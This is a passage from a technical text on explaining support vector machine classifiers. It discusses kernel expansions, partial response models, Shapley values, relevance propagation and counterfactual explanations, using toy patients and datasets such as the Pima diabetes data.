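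Confidentiality is also an obstacle to one natural explanation, showing a patient the earlier patients she resembles. *Explaining Support Vector Machines* (Van Belle, Van Calster and colleagues, 2016) compares this type of explanation to the way doctors draw on experience. But the clinic would have to show her other people's records. Support vectors also make poor illustrations because they are the borderline and surprising cases.

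### Four patients and no separate effects

Take two features, scaled so that 0 is low and 1 is high. Two past patients had diabetes, one low on both features, (0, 0), and one high on both, (1, 1). Two others, at (1, 0) and (0, 1), did not. An SVM trained on these four with γ = 1 and C = 1 gives each of them an α of 1, and b can be zero. The score is a sum of four exponentials, which factors into

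f(x) = (e^(−x₁²) − e^(−(x₁−1)²)) × (e^(−x₂²) − e^(−(x₂−1)²))

Each bracket equals about 0.63 when its feature is 0 and about −0.63 when the feature is 1. The two patients with diabetes therefore score about +0.40 and the other two about −0.40, so the classifier labels all four correctly.

When x₁ rises from 0 to 1, the score of a patient whose x₂ is 0 falls from +0.40 to −0.40, and the classifier stops flagging her. The same change raises the score of a patient whose x₂ is 1 from −0.40 to +0.40, and the classifier starts flagging her. If x₂ is ½, the second bracket is zero and x₁ has no effect. So nobody can tell a patient whether a high x₁ counts for or against her without looking at x₂.

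A reader could see this whole classifier on one coloured square, with x₁ along one side and x₂ along the other, but that is not possible with three features. Consider an example with one past patient at each of the eight corners of a cube, where those with an even number of high features had diabetes. With the same settings, the score is a product of three factors and is about +0.25 or −0.25 at the corners. The score is zero whenever any feature is ½, so every plot of one or two features with the rest held at ½ shows zero everywhere.

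No better set of plots exists. A term that depends on only one or two of the three features has the same value at any two corners that differ only in a feature it ignores, and those corners always have opposite labels. Each term's total over the four positive corners therefore equals its total over the four negative ones, and the same is true of any sum of such terms. The sum can't be above zero at every positive corner and below zero at every negative one, so it misclassifies at least one person.

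### Expanding the kernel

Van Belle and colleagues call an SVM explainable if a sum of contributions, each depending on one or two inputs, can reproduce its decision. By this definition, the classifier with four patients is explainable and the cube is not.

To find out where a real SVM falls, they expand the kernel as a series:

exp(−γ‖x − z‖²) = 1 − γ‖x − z‖² + γ²‖x − z‖⁴/2 − γ³‖x − z‖⁶/6 + …

With three features, ‖x − z‖² is d₁ + d₂ + d₃, where each d is the squared difference on one feature. The term in γ contains each feature on its own. Squaring the sum in the next term produces pairs such as d₁d₂, and cubing it produces the first product of all three, −γ³d₁d₂d₃. The researchers gather everything that involves only one feature into a function of that feature, and everything that involves exactly two into a function of that pair. The rest is the remainder. Repeating this for every support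 vector and adding up the results gives

f(x) = constant + Σ f_p(x_p) + Σ f_pq(x_p, x_q) + remainder

Their approximation drops the remainder, which is safe only if it is small. For three features the remainder of a single kernel can be written exactly, as

(e^(−γd₁) − 1)(e^(−γd₂) − 1)(e^(−γd₃) − 1)

Suppose two patients differ by one unit on each feature. With γ = 2, the readable terms add up to about 0.65, but the remainder, which nobody can plot, is −0.65 and cancels almost all of that, leaving a similarity of only 0.0025. With γ = 1/128, the similarity is 0.98 and the remainder is about −0.0000005.

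The remainder is zero when there are only two features or when the kernel is linear. It is also zero for a polynomial kernel, (a x·z + c)^δ, of degree δ = 2, because no term in the expanded square involves more than two features, and for kernels designed as sums of parts that each use one or two features.

Van Belle and colleagues display the result as a colour-based nomogram. Doctors have long used nomograms, charts on which they read off points for each measurement, add them up and convert the total into a risk. In this version, a coloured bar represents each feature and a coloured square represents each pair of features. Platt's rule then turns the scores into probabilities by fitting a logistic curve to them. The researchers want readers to compare the approximate scores with the real ones and check the size of the remainder before reading the chart.

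### Results on simulated and real data

Each simulated dataset had 1,000 cases, half for training and half for testing. The problems with circles, spirals and a checkerboard had three features, of which only two mattered. Agreement in the table is the share of cases that the approximation and the SVM put in the same class, counted on the training data where the two sets differ:

| Data | Kernel and settings | SVM accuracy on test data | Agreement |
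|---|---|---|---|
| Two circles | Gaussian, γ = 2, C = 0.00001 | 100% | 41% |
| Two circles | Gaussian, γ = 1/128, C = 10 | 100% | remainder negligible |
| Two circles | polynomial, degree 2, C = 0.01 | 100% | exact |
| Checkerboard | Gaussian, γ = 1/16, C = 100,000 | 91% | 56% |
| Checkerboard | polynomial, degree 4, C = 100 | 96% | 99% |
| Overlapping classes | Gaussian, γ = 1/64, C = 100 | 75% | 100% |
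| Iris flowers | Gaussian, γ = 1/32, C = 100 | 96% | 98% |
| Pima diabetes | Gaussian, γ = 1/128, C = 1 | 78% | 100% |
| German credit, six features | polynomial, degree 2, C = 1 | 76% | exact |
| German credit, three features | polynomial, degree 3, C = 0.01 | 76% | 99% |

In the first row, the classifier is perfect, but its approximation does worse than a coin toss. The remainder had a correlation of −0.993 with the term for the two relevant features, so dropping the remainder left that term without the values that offset it. The third feature was noise, so the remainder contained no genuine three-way effect.

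The method failed on the spirals, known as the Swiss roll. Separating two tightly wound classes requires a narrow kernel (the best γ was 4), which produces a large remainder, and no other setting both separated the classes and kept the remainder small. Removing the irrelevant feature first would leave two features and allow an exact chart, but a developer would have to know that it is irrelevant.

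For the diabetes data, the approximation classified every woman the same way as the SVM. In the chart, blood pressure and skin-fold thickness had little importance, as in other analyses of these data, and pairs of variables had almost none. The classifier was trained on 200 women and correctly classified 78% of the women outside the training set, compared with about two thirds if every woman were classified as healthy.

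### How settings decide whether a model can be explained

The same data can therefore produce an explainable SVM and an inexplicable one with the same accuracy. Van Belle and colleagues advise developers to prefer a wider kernel or a lower polynomial degree when several settings perform equally well in cross-validation, which repeatedly trains a model on part of the data and tests it on the rest. For the second model of the circles, they chose the widest kernel that reached at least 95% of the best performance.

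A wide kernel does not by itself make the approximation accurate. The approximation failed on the checkerboard even though its Gaussian kernel was fairly wide, probably because C was 100,000. C is the upper limit on every α, so a large C allows training to multiply tiny differences between cases by enormous numbers, which also magnifies the approximation's tiny remainders.

A wide kernel also makes the SVM closer to a linear model. If the seven diabetes features each have a standard deviation of 1, the average squared distance between two women is 14. With γ = 1/128, the smallest value the researchers tried, the similarity at that distance is still 0.90, so the kernel hardly distinguishes between them and the score is close to a weighted sum of the features. Walters (2025), in *Partial Responses*, a doctoral thesis on interpreting black-box models, objects that there is no point in interpreting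 one that is nearly linear, because a logistic regression would do. The objection is fair, since on the three-feature credit data a logistic regression with pair terms classified about 77% of test cases correctly and the SVM about 76%.

The choice of settings also matters to individual patients. Two classifiers that each misclassify 22% of women may misclassify different women, and could then disagree about as many as 44%. A developer who picks the more explainable of two equally accurate models may therefore change a particular patient's result without changing any figure in the report. The 95% rule can also reduce accuracy. If the best setting classifies 78% of women correctly, the rule permits one that classifies only 74% correctly.

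*Structural interpretability in SVMs with truncated orthogonal polynomial kernels* (Soto-Larrosa, Torrado and Huertas, 2026) confirms that models with similar accuracy can have very different structures. It uses a kernel built from a finite set of polynomials, so the score has an exact expansion. The squared coefficients give the fraction of the model's complexity, measured by the quantity that SVM training penalises, that comes from single features, pairs or larger groups. These fractions differed substantially in four test problems with matched performance.

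Their method could help a developer choose between models, but it wouldn't help a patient much. Even six features with polynomials up to the fifth degree give 46,656 coefficients, and telling her that 30% of the complexity lies in three-way terms doesn't show how those terms affected her score. The method also requires this family of kernels. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (2026) measures something similar for other models, including ensembles of decision trees, by checking how well terms in one or two inputs reconstruct the output. A clinic could reasonably ask for such a figure before buying a classifier.

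### The partial response SVM

Walters, Ortega-Martorell and colleagues (2021), in *The partial response SVM*, turn the SVM into a different model that people can read. They first compute the SVM's score, on the log-odds scale, for a reference patient with the median value of every feature. Then they vary one feature at a time and record the change in the score, which gives a curve for each feature. They also vary two features together and subtract the changes that the separate curves already account for, which gives a surface for each pair. These curves and surfaces are called partial responses. Seven features yield 28 partial responses, made up of 7 curves and 21 surfaces.

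A logistic regression then combines these parts of the SVM, with a Lasso penalty that sets many of their coefficients to zero. It fits the coefficients to the patients' recorded outcomes, not to the SVM's decisions, which produces a new, interpretable model. The chart is exact if a clinic uses this model to make decisions, but if the clinic uses the original SVM, a patient given the chart gets an explanation of a different classifier. Exact Shapley values and relevance propagation instead leave the SVM unchanged and divide one patient's score among the input variables.

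The first step of Walters and colleagues' method differs from the 2016 expansion, although they describe the two as identical. The 2016 method expands each kernel around its own support vector, while theirs expands the whole score around the median patient. With their expansion, a pattern in two features appears in the chart even when the kernel is narrow. This would explain why they could handle the spirals with only three terms and no loss of performance.

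The choice of reference patient brings its own difficulty. Take the patient at (1, 1) in the example with four past patients, who scores +0.40, and expand the score around two different reference patients:

| | Reference (½, ½) | Reference (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 0 | +0.40 |
| x₁ | 0 | −0.80 |
| x₂ | 0 | −0.80 |
| x₁ and x₂ together | +0.40 | +1.60 |
| Score | +0.40 | +0.40 |

Both columns describe the same classifier exactly, but in one neither feature has any effect alone, while in the other each strongly lowers the score and their combination more than offsets this. When Walters averaged over all the patients in the data instead of using a median patient, the curves and the performance hardly changed on his real datasets. That is reassuring for those data, but a patient would need to know whom the chart compares her with.

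On the diabetes data the method has performed at least as well as the SVM it came from. The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen woman with diabetes gets a higher score than one without:

| Test on the Pima data | SVM | Partial response SVM | Terms in the chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single split, 2021 | 0.801 | 0.806 | 7 |
| Split into three parts, 2025 | 0.817 | 0.884 | 5 |
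| Average of 100 resamples, 2025 | 0.747 | 0.771 | at least 14 |

The short chart uses far fewer terms than the 2016 approximation, which used all 28 and had an AUC of 0.780. However, most of the 100 models built from random resamples of the same training women kept nearly every term. Those models used a narrower kernel, and the SVM behind them fit its training data perfectly, a clear sign of overfitting. The short chart therefore depends on the settings and the split as well as on diabetes.

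The partial response SVM's probabilities were also more accurate than the SVM's. A standard test of whether predicted risks match observed rates rejected the SVM decisively (p = 0.0009) and the partial response SVM only narrowly (p = 0.047). The partial response SVM passed the test on the six-feature credit data, where its AUC was 0.754 against the SVM's 0.757. However, it needed 18 of the 21 possible terms there, too many for a short explanation.

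Walters's largest medical test used 7,532 intensive care admissions to predict death in hospital. With 14 features, the SVM had an AUC of 0.732 on new patients, and the partial response version raised this to 0.794, with 54 terms. Ordinary logistic regression reached 0.797 with 14 weights. Walters concludes that SVMs are not well suited to data with weak nonlinearities. A hospital with these data could use logistic regression instead and would not need an explainable SVM.

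### A patient with a chart

Suppose a clinic uses the seven-term model from 2021, and the model flags a woman as probably diabetic. Her chart has five curves, for glucose, body mass index, age, pregnancies and pedigree, and two coloured squares for pairs of variables. She can check whether her measurements are right. If someone typed a glucose of 168 instead of 118, she can read off the contribution of the correct value, do the same for any square that includes glucose, and see whether the new total still counts as high risk. The chart would give her something specific to dispute, and she could do more with it than the sender of a wrongly filtered email could do with a list of 1,899 weights.

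The chart is less useful as advice. She can't change her age, her family history or the number of her pregnancies. She can see how much a lower body mass index would reduce her score, but a lower score wouldn't necessarily mean a lower risk, as with the loan applicant who tidied up her account. Van Belle and colleagues hope such charts will explain treatment choices to patients and help them keep to their therapy, but they tested the method on datasets, not with patients.

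Pair terms make the chart easy to misread. In the same paper, the researchers use the three-feature credit model to compare three loan applicants, and the bar for credit duration shows that a longer loan makes an applicant less creditworthy. Yet when they extend one applicant's loan from 35 to 50 months, her main effect falls by 0.84 points while two pair terms rise by 0.73 and 0.89, so her score rises by 0.78 points. An applicant who looked only at the bar would ask for a shorter loan and lower her score. The number of squares also grows quickly with the number of features. Seven features have 21 pairs, 24 features have 276, and the spam filter's dictionary would have about 1.8 million.

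Some of the curves may be wrong. In the diabetes model, risk rises slightly at very low values of glucose and body mass index. Walters suggests that such values may be unhealthy, or that the rise may be an artefact of the Gaussian kernel, which tends to produce round boundaries. A patient with low glucose can't tell which explanation is right. Walters prints a histogram under each curve to show where there are few patients, and adds error bars from the 100 resamples. These bars show the uncertainty of the average curve, but a patient would get the curve from a single model, which varies about ten times as much.

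A doctor is better placed to judge the bends in the chart, and Van Belle and colleagues point out that experts could reject a model whose workings contradict medical knowledge even if it tests well. But the doctor would also have to know that the data came only from women of Pima heritage who were at least 21 years old. The chart would look just as precise for a man or a woman of different ancestry, because none of the seven features records whom the model learned from.

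## Handwritten digits and the methods that explain an unchanged support vector machine

The partial response SVM gives a patient a readable chart, but it replaces the original classifier. A clinic that wants to keep its Gaussian SVM needs a method that explains individual decisions without changing the model. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues proposed an early method of this kind in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2009). At the time, decision trees were the only classifiers they knew of that explained individual decisions. One of their test cases was an SVM that distinguished handwritten twos from eights.

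The SVM's training set contained 47 twos and 53 eights, each an image of 16 by 16 pixels, or 256 features. The SVM correctly classified all the training images and 95 of 100 new ones. Digits are a convenient test because anyone can look at the image and judge whether an explanation makes sense, which is not possible with a loan application.

### Explanation vectors and a substitute classifier

An explanation vector has one number for each pixel, which measures how fast the probability of the other digit would rise if that pixel's value went up slightly. In mathematical terms, it is the gradient of that probability at the image x₀:

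ζ(x₀) = ∇P(other class | x), evaluated at x = x₀

An SVM outputs a score and not a probability, and with a Gaussian kernel the slope of the score can mislead. Far from all the training examples every similarity falls towards zero, the score flattens out, and its slope can point away from the class it ought to point to. The researchers therefore built a substitute, a Parzen window classifier. In it, every training image votes for the label that the SVM gave it, and nearby images have more weight:

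p̂(c | x) = Σ k(x − xᵢ) over images labelled c / Σ k(x − xᵢ) over all images

Here k is a Gaussian curve, and the researchers chose its width σ so that the substitute would agree with the SVM as often as possible. The two disagreed on 2% of the test images.

With two classes, the gradient of the substitute simplifies to

ζ(x₀) = p̂(own class) × p̂(other class) × (m_other − m_own) / σ²

where m_own and m_other are averages of the training images with each label, weighted by their closeness to x₀. Apart from a scaling factor, the explanation of a two is a local average eight minus a local average two. It shows where eights of roughly this shape have ink that twos lack, and the reverse.

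The results looked sensible. For several twos, the vector marked the missing strokes that would turn them into eights. When the researchers added the vector to an image step by step, many twos became eights, though some eights never became twos. One of the training "twos" was a dash included by mistake. Its explanation looked as reasonable as the others, so it would not have alerted a reader to the error.

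The 2% figure measures only how often the labels agree. The formula uses only the SVM's labels, so two classifiers that label every image alike get the same explanations, as Baehrens and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a scanner left a faint smudge on every image of an eight. One SVM might rely on the smudge and another on the strokes, but if their labels matched, both explanations would highlight the smudge and the strokes.

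Another of their models, a Gaussian process classifier, needed no substitute because it outputs probabilities itself. It predicted whether chemical compounds cause mutations, using counts of 142 substructures. The researchers ranked the substructures by their average gradient over 4,512 test compounds. Nine of the ten that chemists already knew to cause mutations came near the top, and the five known to counteract them ranked 138th of 142 on average. The gradients also reflected a known exception. Epoxide groups usually make a molecule mutagenic, but not in steroids, and almost all steroids with an epoxide group had gradients just below zero. This is good evidence for the method, but it depended on chemical knowledge that predated the model.

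A gradient can also be zero for a feature that fully determines the prediction. If healthy patients have middling values of some measurement and sick patients have low or high ones, the slope at the centre of the healthy group is zero, because a move in either direction makes illness more likely. Baehrens and colleagues suggest using second derivatives in such cases, which can identify the feature but not a direction. Second derivatives also fail where the probability is completely flat.

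### Rules and similar patients

Other researchers tried to turn SVMs into rules. A common approach is to train a decision tree on the labels the SVM assigns, instead of the true outcomes, and read its branches as if-then rules. This would exactly reproduce the decisions of the small classifier with four past patients, in which one of the two with diabetes was low on both features and the other was high on both. Its score changes sign exactly where a feature equals ½, so it flags a patient if both features are below ½ or both are above it.

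Most curved boundaries are harder to express as rules. A decision tree normally splits on one feature at a time, so it can only approximate a circle with a series of steps. Adding steps brings the tree closer to the original boundary but lengthens the list of rules, until a patient would find them as hard to follow as the formula.

Another old idea is to show a person a similar past case. *Counterfactual Explanations for Support Vector Machine Models* (Salazar, Denton and Salleb-Aouissi, 2022) describes earlier systems that searched the training data, or in some versions the support vectors, for the nearest case with the desired outcome. Confidentiality is again the obstacle, because a patient flagged as diabetic would be shown another woman's medical record. Removing the name may not be enough, since someone who knows the woman could recognise her from the combination of her age, number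 of pregnancies and blood glucose.

### The Shapley value and its cost

Feature attributions avoid this problem because they report only the patient's own features. The most widely used ones go back to Lloyd Shapley, who in 1953 worked out a way to divide the winnings of a team among its players. In a classifier, the features are the players and the score is the winnings. The share of feature j is

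φⱼ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × (v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S))

where d is the number of features, S runs over every set of features that leaves out j, |S| is the size of the set, and v(S) is the score when the model has only the features in S. The fraction in square brackets has a simple meaning. If the features arrive one at a time in random order, φⱼ is the average change in the score when feature j arrives. The shares always add up to the difference between the score with all the features and the score with none.

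The amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of features, d, because each feature can be in or out of a set, which gives 2ᵈ sets. The seven diabetes features give 128 sets, and 20 features give about a million. If the spam filter had used a Gaussian kernel, the number of sets to evaluate for its 1,899 words would have 572 digits. SHAP and similar methods therefore evaluate a sample of the sets and estimate the rest, and the estimate may be poor. In chemistry, exact values first became available for SVMs with the Tanimoto kernel, a measure of chemical similarity. *Differences in learning characteristics between support vector machine and random forest models* notes that approximate values correlated poorly with the exact ones.

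Mohammadi, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Amortized Linear-time Exact Shapley Value for Product-Kernel Methods*, compute the shares exactly for a large family of kernels that includes the Gaussian. Its similarity is a product with one factor for each feature:

K(x, xᵢ) = k₁ᵢ × k₂ᵢ × … × k_dᵢ, where kⱼᵢ = exp(−γ(xⱼ − xᵢⱼ)²)

The method removes a feature by replacing its factor with 1. With γ fixed, the factor is 1 when two patients have identical values. Removing glucose therefore treats the new patient as though she had the same glucose reading as every stored patient at once, which is impossible for a real person. But the clinic does not have to choose a group of patients whose readings would replace the missing one, and v(S) can be computed directly as the sum over support vectors of αᵢyᵢ times the remaining factors.

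The product form also removes the need to list the sets. When feature j joins a set, each support vector's product changes by (kⱼᵢ − 1) times its old value. All sets of the same size have the same weight in Shapley's formula, so for each size the algorithm needs only the sum of the products of that many factors. Suppose there are three other features, with factors a, b and c. Then

(1 + as)(1 + bs)(1 + cs) = 1 + (a + b + c)s + (ab + ac + bc)s² + abc·s³

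The coefficients on the right contain the products for all eight sets, grouped by size. Multiplying in one factor at a time takes about d² steps, while listing every set takes 2ᵈ. The algorithm stores the partial results from the left and from the right, reuses them across features, and computes all d shares in about d²n steps for n stored records.

With 1,000 features, this took 2.65 seconds per explanation, and the shares added up to the correct total within about two trillionths. Mohammadi and colleagues also tested sampling on a model with 50 features. The relative error, summed over all 50 features, was above 9 with 200 sampled sets and still above 1 with 10,000. A sum of 9 averages about 18% per feature, and a sum of 1 averages 2%. An error of 18% could easily change which reason comes first in a letter to a patient.

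The algorithm doesn't cover every kernel. A polynomial kernel, for example, is not a product with one factor per feature.

"Exact" also refers only to the arithmetic, once somebody has decided what removing a feature means. Mastropietro, Feldmann and Bajorath (2023), in *Calculation of exact Shapley values for explaining support vector machine models*, had already found a quadratic-time method for Gaussian SVMs with yes-or-no features, such as whether a molecule contains a certain substructure. They give the empty set of features a similarity of 0, while Mohammadi and colleagues give it 1. Take two molecules that have two substructures in common and differ on two others, with γ = ½. Their similarity is e⁻¹, or 0.37, and the two methods divide it as follows:

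| | Value with no features | Each shared feature | Each differing feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mastropietro and colleagues | 0 | +0.25 | −0.07 |
| Mohammadi and colleagues | 1 | 0 | −0.32 |

Both rows correctly reach 0.37, but one explains the molecules' similarity by the features they share, while the other explains why they are less than identical by the features they don't share. Mastropietro and colleagues found only limited correlation between their exact values and SHAP's, and conclude that exact calculation is needed. Some of the disagreement may arise because the two methods treat missing features differently, which more computing power wouldn't change.

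### The same explanation for opposite patients

In the classifier with four past patients, a new patient who is low on both features, at (0, 0), scores +0.40, and so does one who is high on both, at (1, 1). The classifier flags them both. The product-kernel method gives these values:

| Features the model has | Patient at (0, 0) | Patient at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ only | 0 | 0 |
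| x₂ only | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ and x₂ | +0.40 | +0.40 |

Adding the first feature changes nothing, and adding the second raises the output by 0.40, so each feature gets the average, +0.20. The two patients have opposite values on everything the clinic measured, yet they get the same explanation. Neither can learn from it that her x₁ counts against her only in combination with her x₂, because the Shapley value splits the combination's effect equally between the two features. The treatment of missing features does not cause the problem here, since both versions of SHAP give the same shares when the four past patients are the comparison group.

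The problem is worse with three features. In the example with past patients at the corners of a cube, four different kinds of patient get a positive score, and all four get the same explanation of +0.08 on each feature.

The slope of the score does distinguish the two patients: it is −0.47 for each feature at (0, 0) and +0.47 at (1, 1), so a slightly higher x₁ would help the first patient and hurt the second. But the first patient could not rely on the slope as advice. If she followed it, she would raise both features equally, and her score would fall to zero at (½, ½) and then rise again without ever going below zero. Raising either feature alone past ½ would take her across the boundary.

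### A support vector machine as a three-layer network

A Gaussian SVM's score has peaks and troughs near the stored patients, where its slope often doesn't point towards the boundary. Bley and colleagues get round this by rewriting the SVM as a small neural network, without any new training. Let i stand for the support vectors with diabetes and j for those without, and let uᵢ and uⱼ be their records. The first layer has one unit for every pair:

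zᵢⱼ = 2(uᵢ − uⱼ)·(x − mᵢⱼ) + (1/γ) log(αᵢ/αⱼ)

where mᵢⱼ is the midpoint between the two records. Leaving aside the last term, zᵢⱼ is positive if the new patient is closer to i than to j. The second layer takes a smoothed maximum over the patients with diabetes, and the third a smoothed minimum over those without:

hⱼ = (1/γ) log Σᵢ exp(γzᵢⱼ)

g(x) = −(1/γ) log Σⱼ exp(−γhⱼ)

Roughly, the network flags a new patient if, for every stored patient without diabetes, a stored patient with diabetes resembles the new patient more. The SVM's constant b is an extra term in one of the two upper layers.

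The network makes the same decisions as the SVM but doesn't produce the same score. Write P for the sum of αᵢK(x, uᵢ) over the patients with diabetes and N for the same sum over those without, and let b be zero. The SVM computes P − N, while the three layers together come to

g(x) = (1/γ) log(P/N)

The SVM's score and g are both positive exactly when P is greater than N, but their sizes can be very different. For example, with a single feature, one stored patient with diabetes at 1, one without at 0, and γ = α = 1, a new patient at 1 has an SVM score of 0.63 and a g of 1. Another at 5 has an SVM score of about 0.0000001, because she resembles nobody in the data, but her g is 9. The tiny SVM score was the only sign that the data included no patients like her, and an explanation of g makes her look like a clear case. A clinic that sets its threshold somewhere other than zero, or converts the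 SVM's scores into probabilities, would also need an explanation of the original score.

Bley and colleagues then apply layer-wise relevance propagation, a technique for neural networks that passes the output back through the layers to the inputs. Each pair of support vectors gets a fraction pᵢpⱼ of the output, which is larger the closer both are to the new patient. The share of feature k is then

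Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢpⱼ × 2(uᵢₖ − uⱼₖ) × (xₖ − η·mᵢⱼₖ)

A feature gets a large share if nearby patients with and without diabetes differ on it and the new patient's value is well to one side of the point of comparison. The setting η, between 0 and 1, moves that point from the average patient to the midpoint of each pair. Because pᵢ is the same for every j, the double sum splits into separate sums, and an explanation takes about as much computation as running the classifier twice.

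This method also fails to distinguish the two opposite patients. With the features centred on zero, as the researchers prepare their data, it gives each feature +0.38 at both (0, 0) and (1, 1). Unlike Shapley values, the shares need not add up to the output. Here they total 0.76, while the output g is 0.43.

Comparing many explanations can show how properties combine to affect a prediction, which a single explanation hides. Bley and colleagues explained an SVM's predictions for all 4,894 white wines in a dataset and plotted each chemical property's contribution to the prediction against its value. In wines with little chloride, a medium sugar content counted most towards quality, while in wines with a lot of chloride, more sugar steadily counted against it. A developer could run the same analysis on a clinic's patients, but each patient's own explanation would be a single point on the plot,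 which is too little to show such a pattern.

### The feature-removal test

To compare methods, Bley and colleagues reserved 300 cases from each dataset and removed their features in the order in which an explanation ranked them. They filled the gaps with values that fitted the remaining features, and recorded +1 for as long as the original decision held and −1 once it had changed. The average lies between −1 and 1, and a low value means that the explanation put the decisive features first. The table gives seven of the eleven datasets. Occlusion removes one feature at a time and records the change in the score:

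| Data | γ | Relevance propagation | SHAP | Occlusion | Largest standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia images | 3 | 0.354 | 0.587 | 0.494 | 0.039 |
| Breast images | 3 | 0.040 | 0.345 | 0.185 | 0.065 |
| Diabetes risk | 3 | 0.234 | 0.336 | 0.318 | 0.048 |
| Wine quality | 10 | 0.277 | 0.326 | 0.359 | 0.020 |
| Real estate | 10 | 0.385 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.044 |
| Breast cancer (table) | 0.01 | 0.503 | 0.505 | 0.505 | 0.036 |
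| Car evaluation | 3 | 0.058 | 0.023 | 0.090 | 0.021 |

Relevance propagation came first on six of the eleven datasets and second on two. On four of those six, the first four in the table, its lead over the runner-up was larger than the largest standard deviation. Its advantage was greatest on images, where removing a single pixel reveals little. For the breast cancer measurements, the kernel was so wide that the SVM was almost linear, and the choice of explanation method made little difference.

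SHAP used only ten random feature orders for each case in this comparison, so the results mainly show that relevance propagation is better than a low-compute estimate of the Shapley value. Bley and colleagues did not test exact Shapley values. A suppressor can also pass a removal test, as the toy bank's seasonal figure did, so a good result shows that an explanation identifies the features the SVM uses, but not that those features cause diabetes.

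### Counterfactuals and the wide margin

A counterfactual does distinguish the opposite patients. The one at (0, 0) would avoid the flag if either feature rose above ½, and the one at (1, 1) if either fell below it. Finding the nearest such change in a real model is an optimisation problem, which Salazar and colleagues solve for linear SVMs. For a flagged patient x, they look for the x′ that makes

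Σ Wₖ(xₖ − x′ₖ)²

as small as possible, on condition that w·x′ + b ≤ −1. A large Wₖ discourages changes to feature k, and an infinite one rules them out, which is appropriate for family history. Some features are categories that can't take fractional values, so the task becomes a mixed integer program, a type of problem for which standard solvers exist. Further conditions can keep x′ close to a typical member of the other class, take account of correlations or limit the number of features that change.

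The condition requires a score of −1, the far edge of the SVM's empty strip, although 0 would be enough to change the decision. This puts x′ at a distance of 1/‖w‖ from the boundary. Salazar and colleagues prove that a person who misses x′ by less than this distance, in any direction, still gets the new decision. They call these counterfactuals maximally stable because SVM training favours a wide strip.

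This stability makes the advice more demanding. Suppose the loan formula from the opening example came from a linear SVM. The applicant scored 0.5, and an income just above €4,000 a month would have brought her below zero. To reach −1, she would need €6,000 a month or would have to clear both late payments from her record, when clearing one would have been enough to bring her below zero. A smaller C during training widens the strip and makes the advice even more demanding.

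The proof also assumes that w and b stay the same. If an applicant spends a year raising her income, the bank may well have retrained the model by then, and the theorem does not cover that case. The extra distance gives her some protection, but nobody can tell her how much.

Salazar and colleagues applied the method to three women in the Pima data:

| | Glucose | Diastolic blood pressure | Insulin | Body mass index |
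|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient I | 171 → 135 | 72 → 75 | 135 → 140 | 33 → 25 |
| Patient II | 155 → 110 | 62 → 66 | 495 → 501 | 34 → 24 |
| Patient III | 160 → 115 | 54 → 58 | 175 → 181 | 30 → 21 |

If patient I is 1.60 metres tall, she would have to lose about 20 kilograms. All three patients would also have to raise their blood pressure slightly. The model evidently gives blood pressure a negative weight, perhaps because it cancels noise in another measurement, so the optimiser raises it. No doctor would advise this. The researchers warn against drawing causal conclusions and recommend combining the method with expert knowledge.

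They also conclude that their approach outperforms standard ones, but their figures only partly support this. On average, the feature that changed most moved by 47 percentile points with their basic method, 78 with DiCE, a general-purpose method, and 39 with the nearest support vector. The nearest support vector also beat the basic method on a measure that penalises extreme values, though a version of their method that changes fewer features did better than both. So the old practice of pointing to a similar past case performed well, although it reduces privacy.

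The search is harder for kernel SVMs because the problem is no longer convex. A solver can stop at a change that is smaller than all similar ones but not the smallest overall. In *Robust Explanations for Private Support Vector Machines*, Mochaourab, Sinha and colleagues (2021) accept a good solution that may not be the smallest change. They draw a line from the patient to a prototype of the other class and repeatedly halve it to find the boundary. In their experiments, the prototype is the average of the class. This would fail for the four past patients because both groups average (½, ½), where the score is zero.

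Mochaourab and colleagues are mainly concerned with the privacy of the people in the training data. They approximate the Gaussian kernel with 100 computed features, so a clinic can release 100 weights instead of its patients' records, and they add random noise to the weights. A counterfactual calculated from the noisy weights may be wrong for the true ones. To be 90% sure that it holds, the new score has to clear zero by at least 2.28·λ‖φ(x)‖, where λ is the scale of the noise and φ(x) is the list of computed features. Stronger privacy requires a larger λ. On breast cancer data, the required changes grew with the level of privacy, and at the highest levels the classifier was right only about half the time, so protecting past patients makes the advice to new patients less useful.

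### An exact explanation of a wrong record

Computation is no longer much of an obstacle to explaining Gaussian SVMs. A clinic can divide a score exactly among hundreds of features in under a second, and the result describes the clinic's own classifier, whereas Baehrens and colleagues had to explain a substitute. But a patient may not be able to use the result. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, define explainability relative to an audience, which has to find the model's workings clear or easy to understand. A feature-removal test doesn't involve an audience, and its average over 300 cases can also hide explanations that are less accurate for one group than for another.

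Suppose a patient's true features are (0, 1), but someone recorded them as (1, 1). Her SVM score should have been −0.40, but it is +0.40, so she is flagged. The exact Shapley value of each feature is +0.20. If the clinic shows her the recorded values, she can spot the mistake in x₁. But if she then reads the Shapley value of x₁ as the effect of correcting it, she will subtract 0.20 from 0.40 and conclude that she would have been flagged anyway.

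A counterfactual might help her by stating that she would not have been flagged if x₁ had been low. But it could instead name an equally small change in x₂, and then she would not learn that the error decided her case. Rerunning the SVM on the corrected record would show whether it did, but only the clinic can do that, and giving her an explanation doesn't oblige it to.

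## Experiments on whether explanations are equally accurate for every group

In 2022, two research teams tested whether explanations are equally accurate for women and men and across racial groups. Both teams tested LIME, which works quite differently from the exact methods for SVMs.

### LIME step by step

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, explains one decision at a time and needs only the ability to run the model. To explain a bank's refusal, it goes through four steps:

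1. It makes many altered copies of the application, for instance with slightly more income or one late payment fewer.
2. It runs the bank's model on every copy and records the outputs.
3. It weights each copy by its closeness to the real application, typically as exp(−d²/σ²), where d is the distance and σ sets how fast the weight falls.
4. It fits a simple model, usually a linear score, to the weighted results. The coefficients of this stand-in model are the explanation.

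LIME picks the simple model g that minimizes L(f, g, π) + Ω(g). L measures the disagreement between g and the bank's model f, weighted by closeness π, and Ω penalizes g's complexity.

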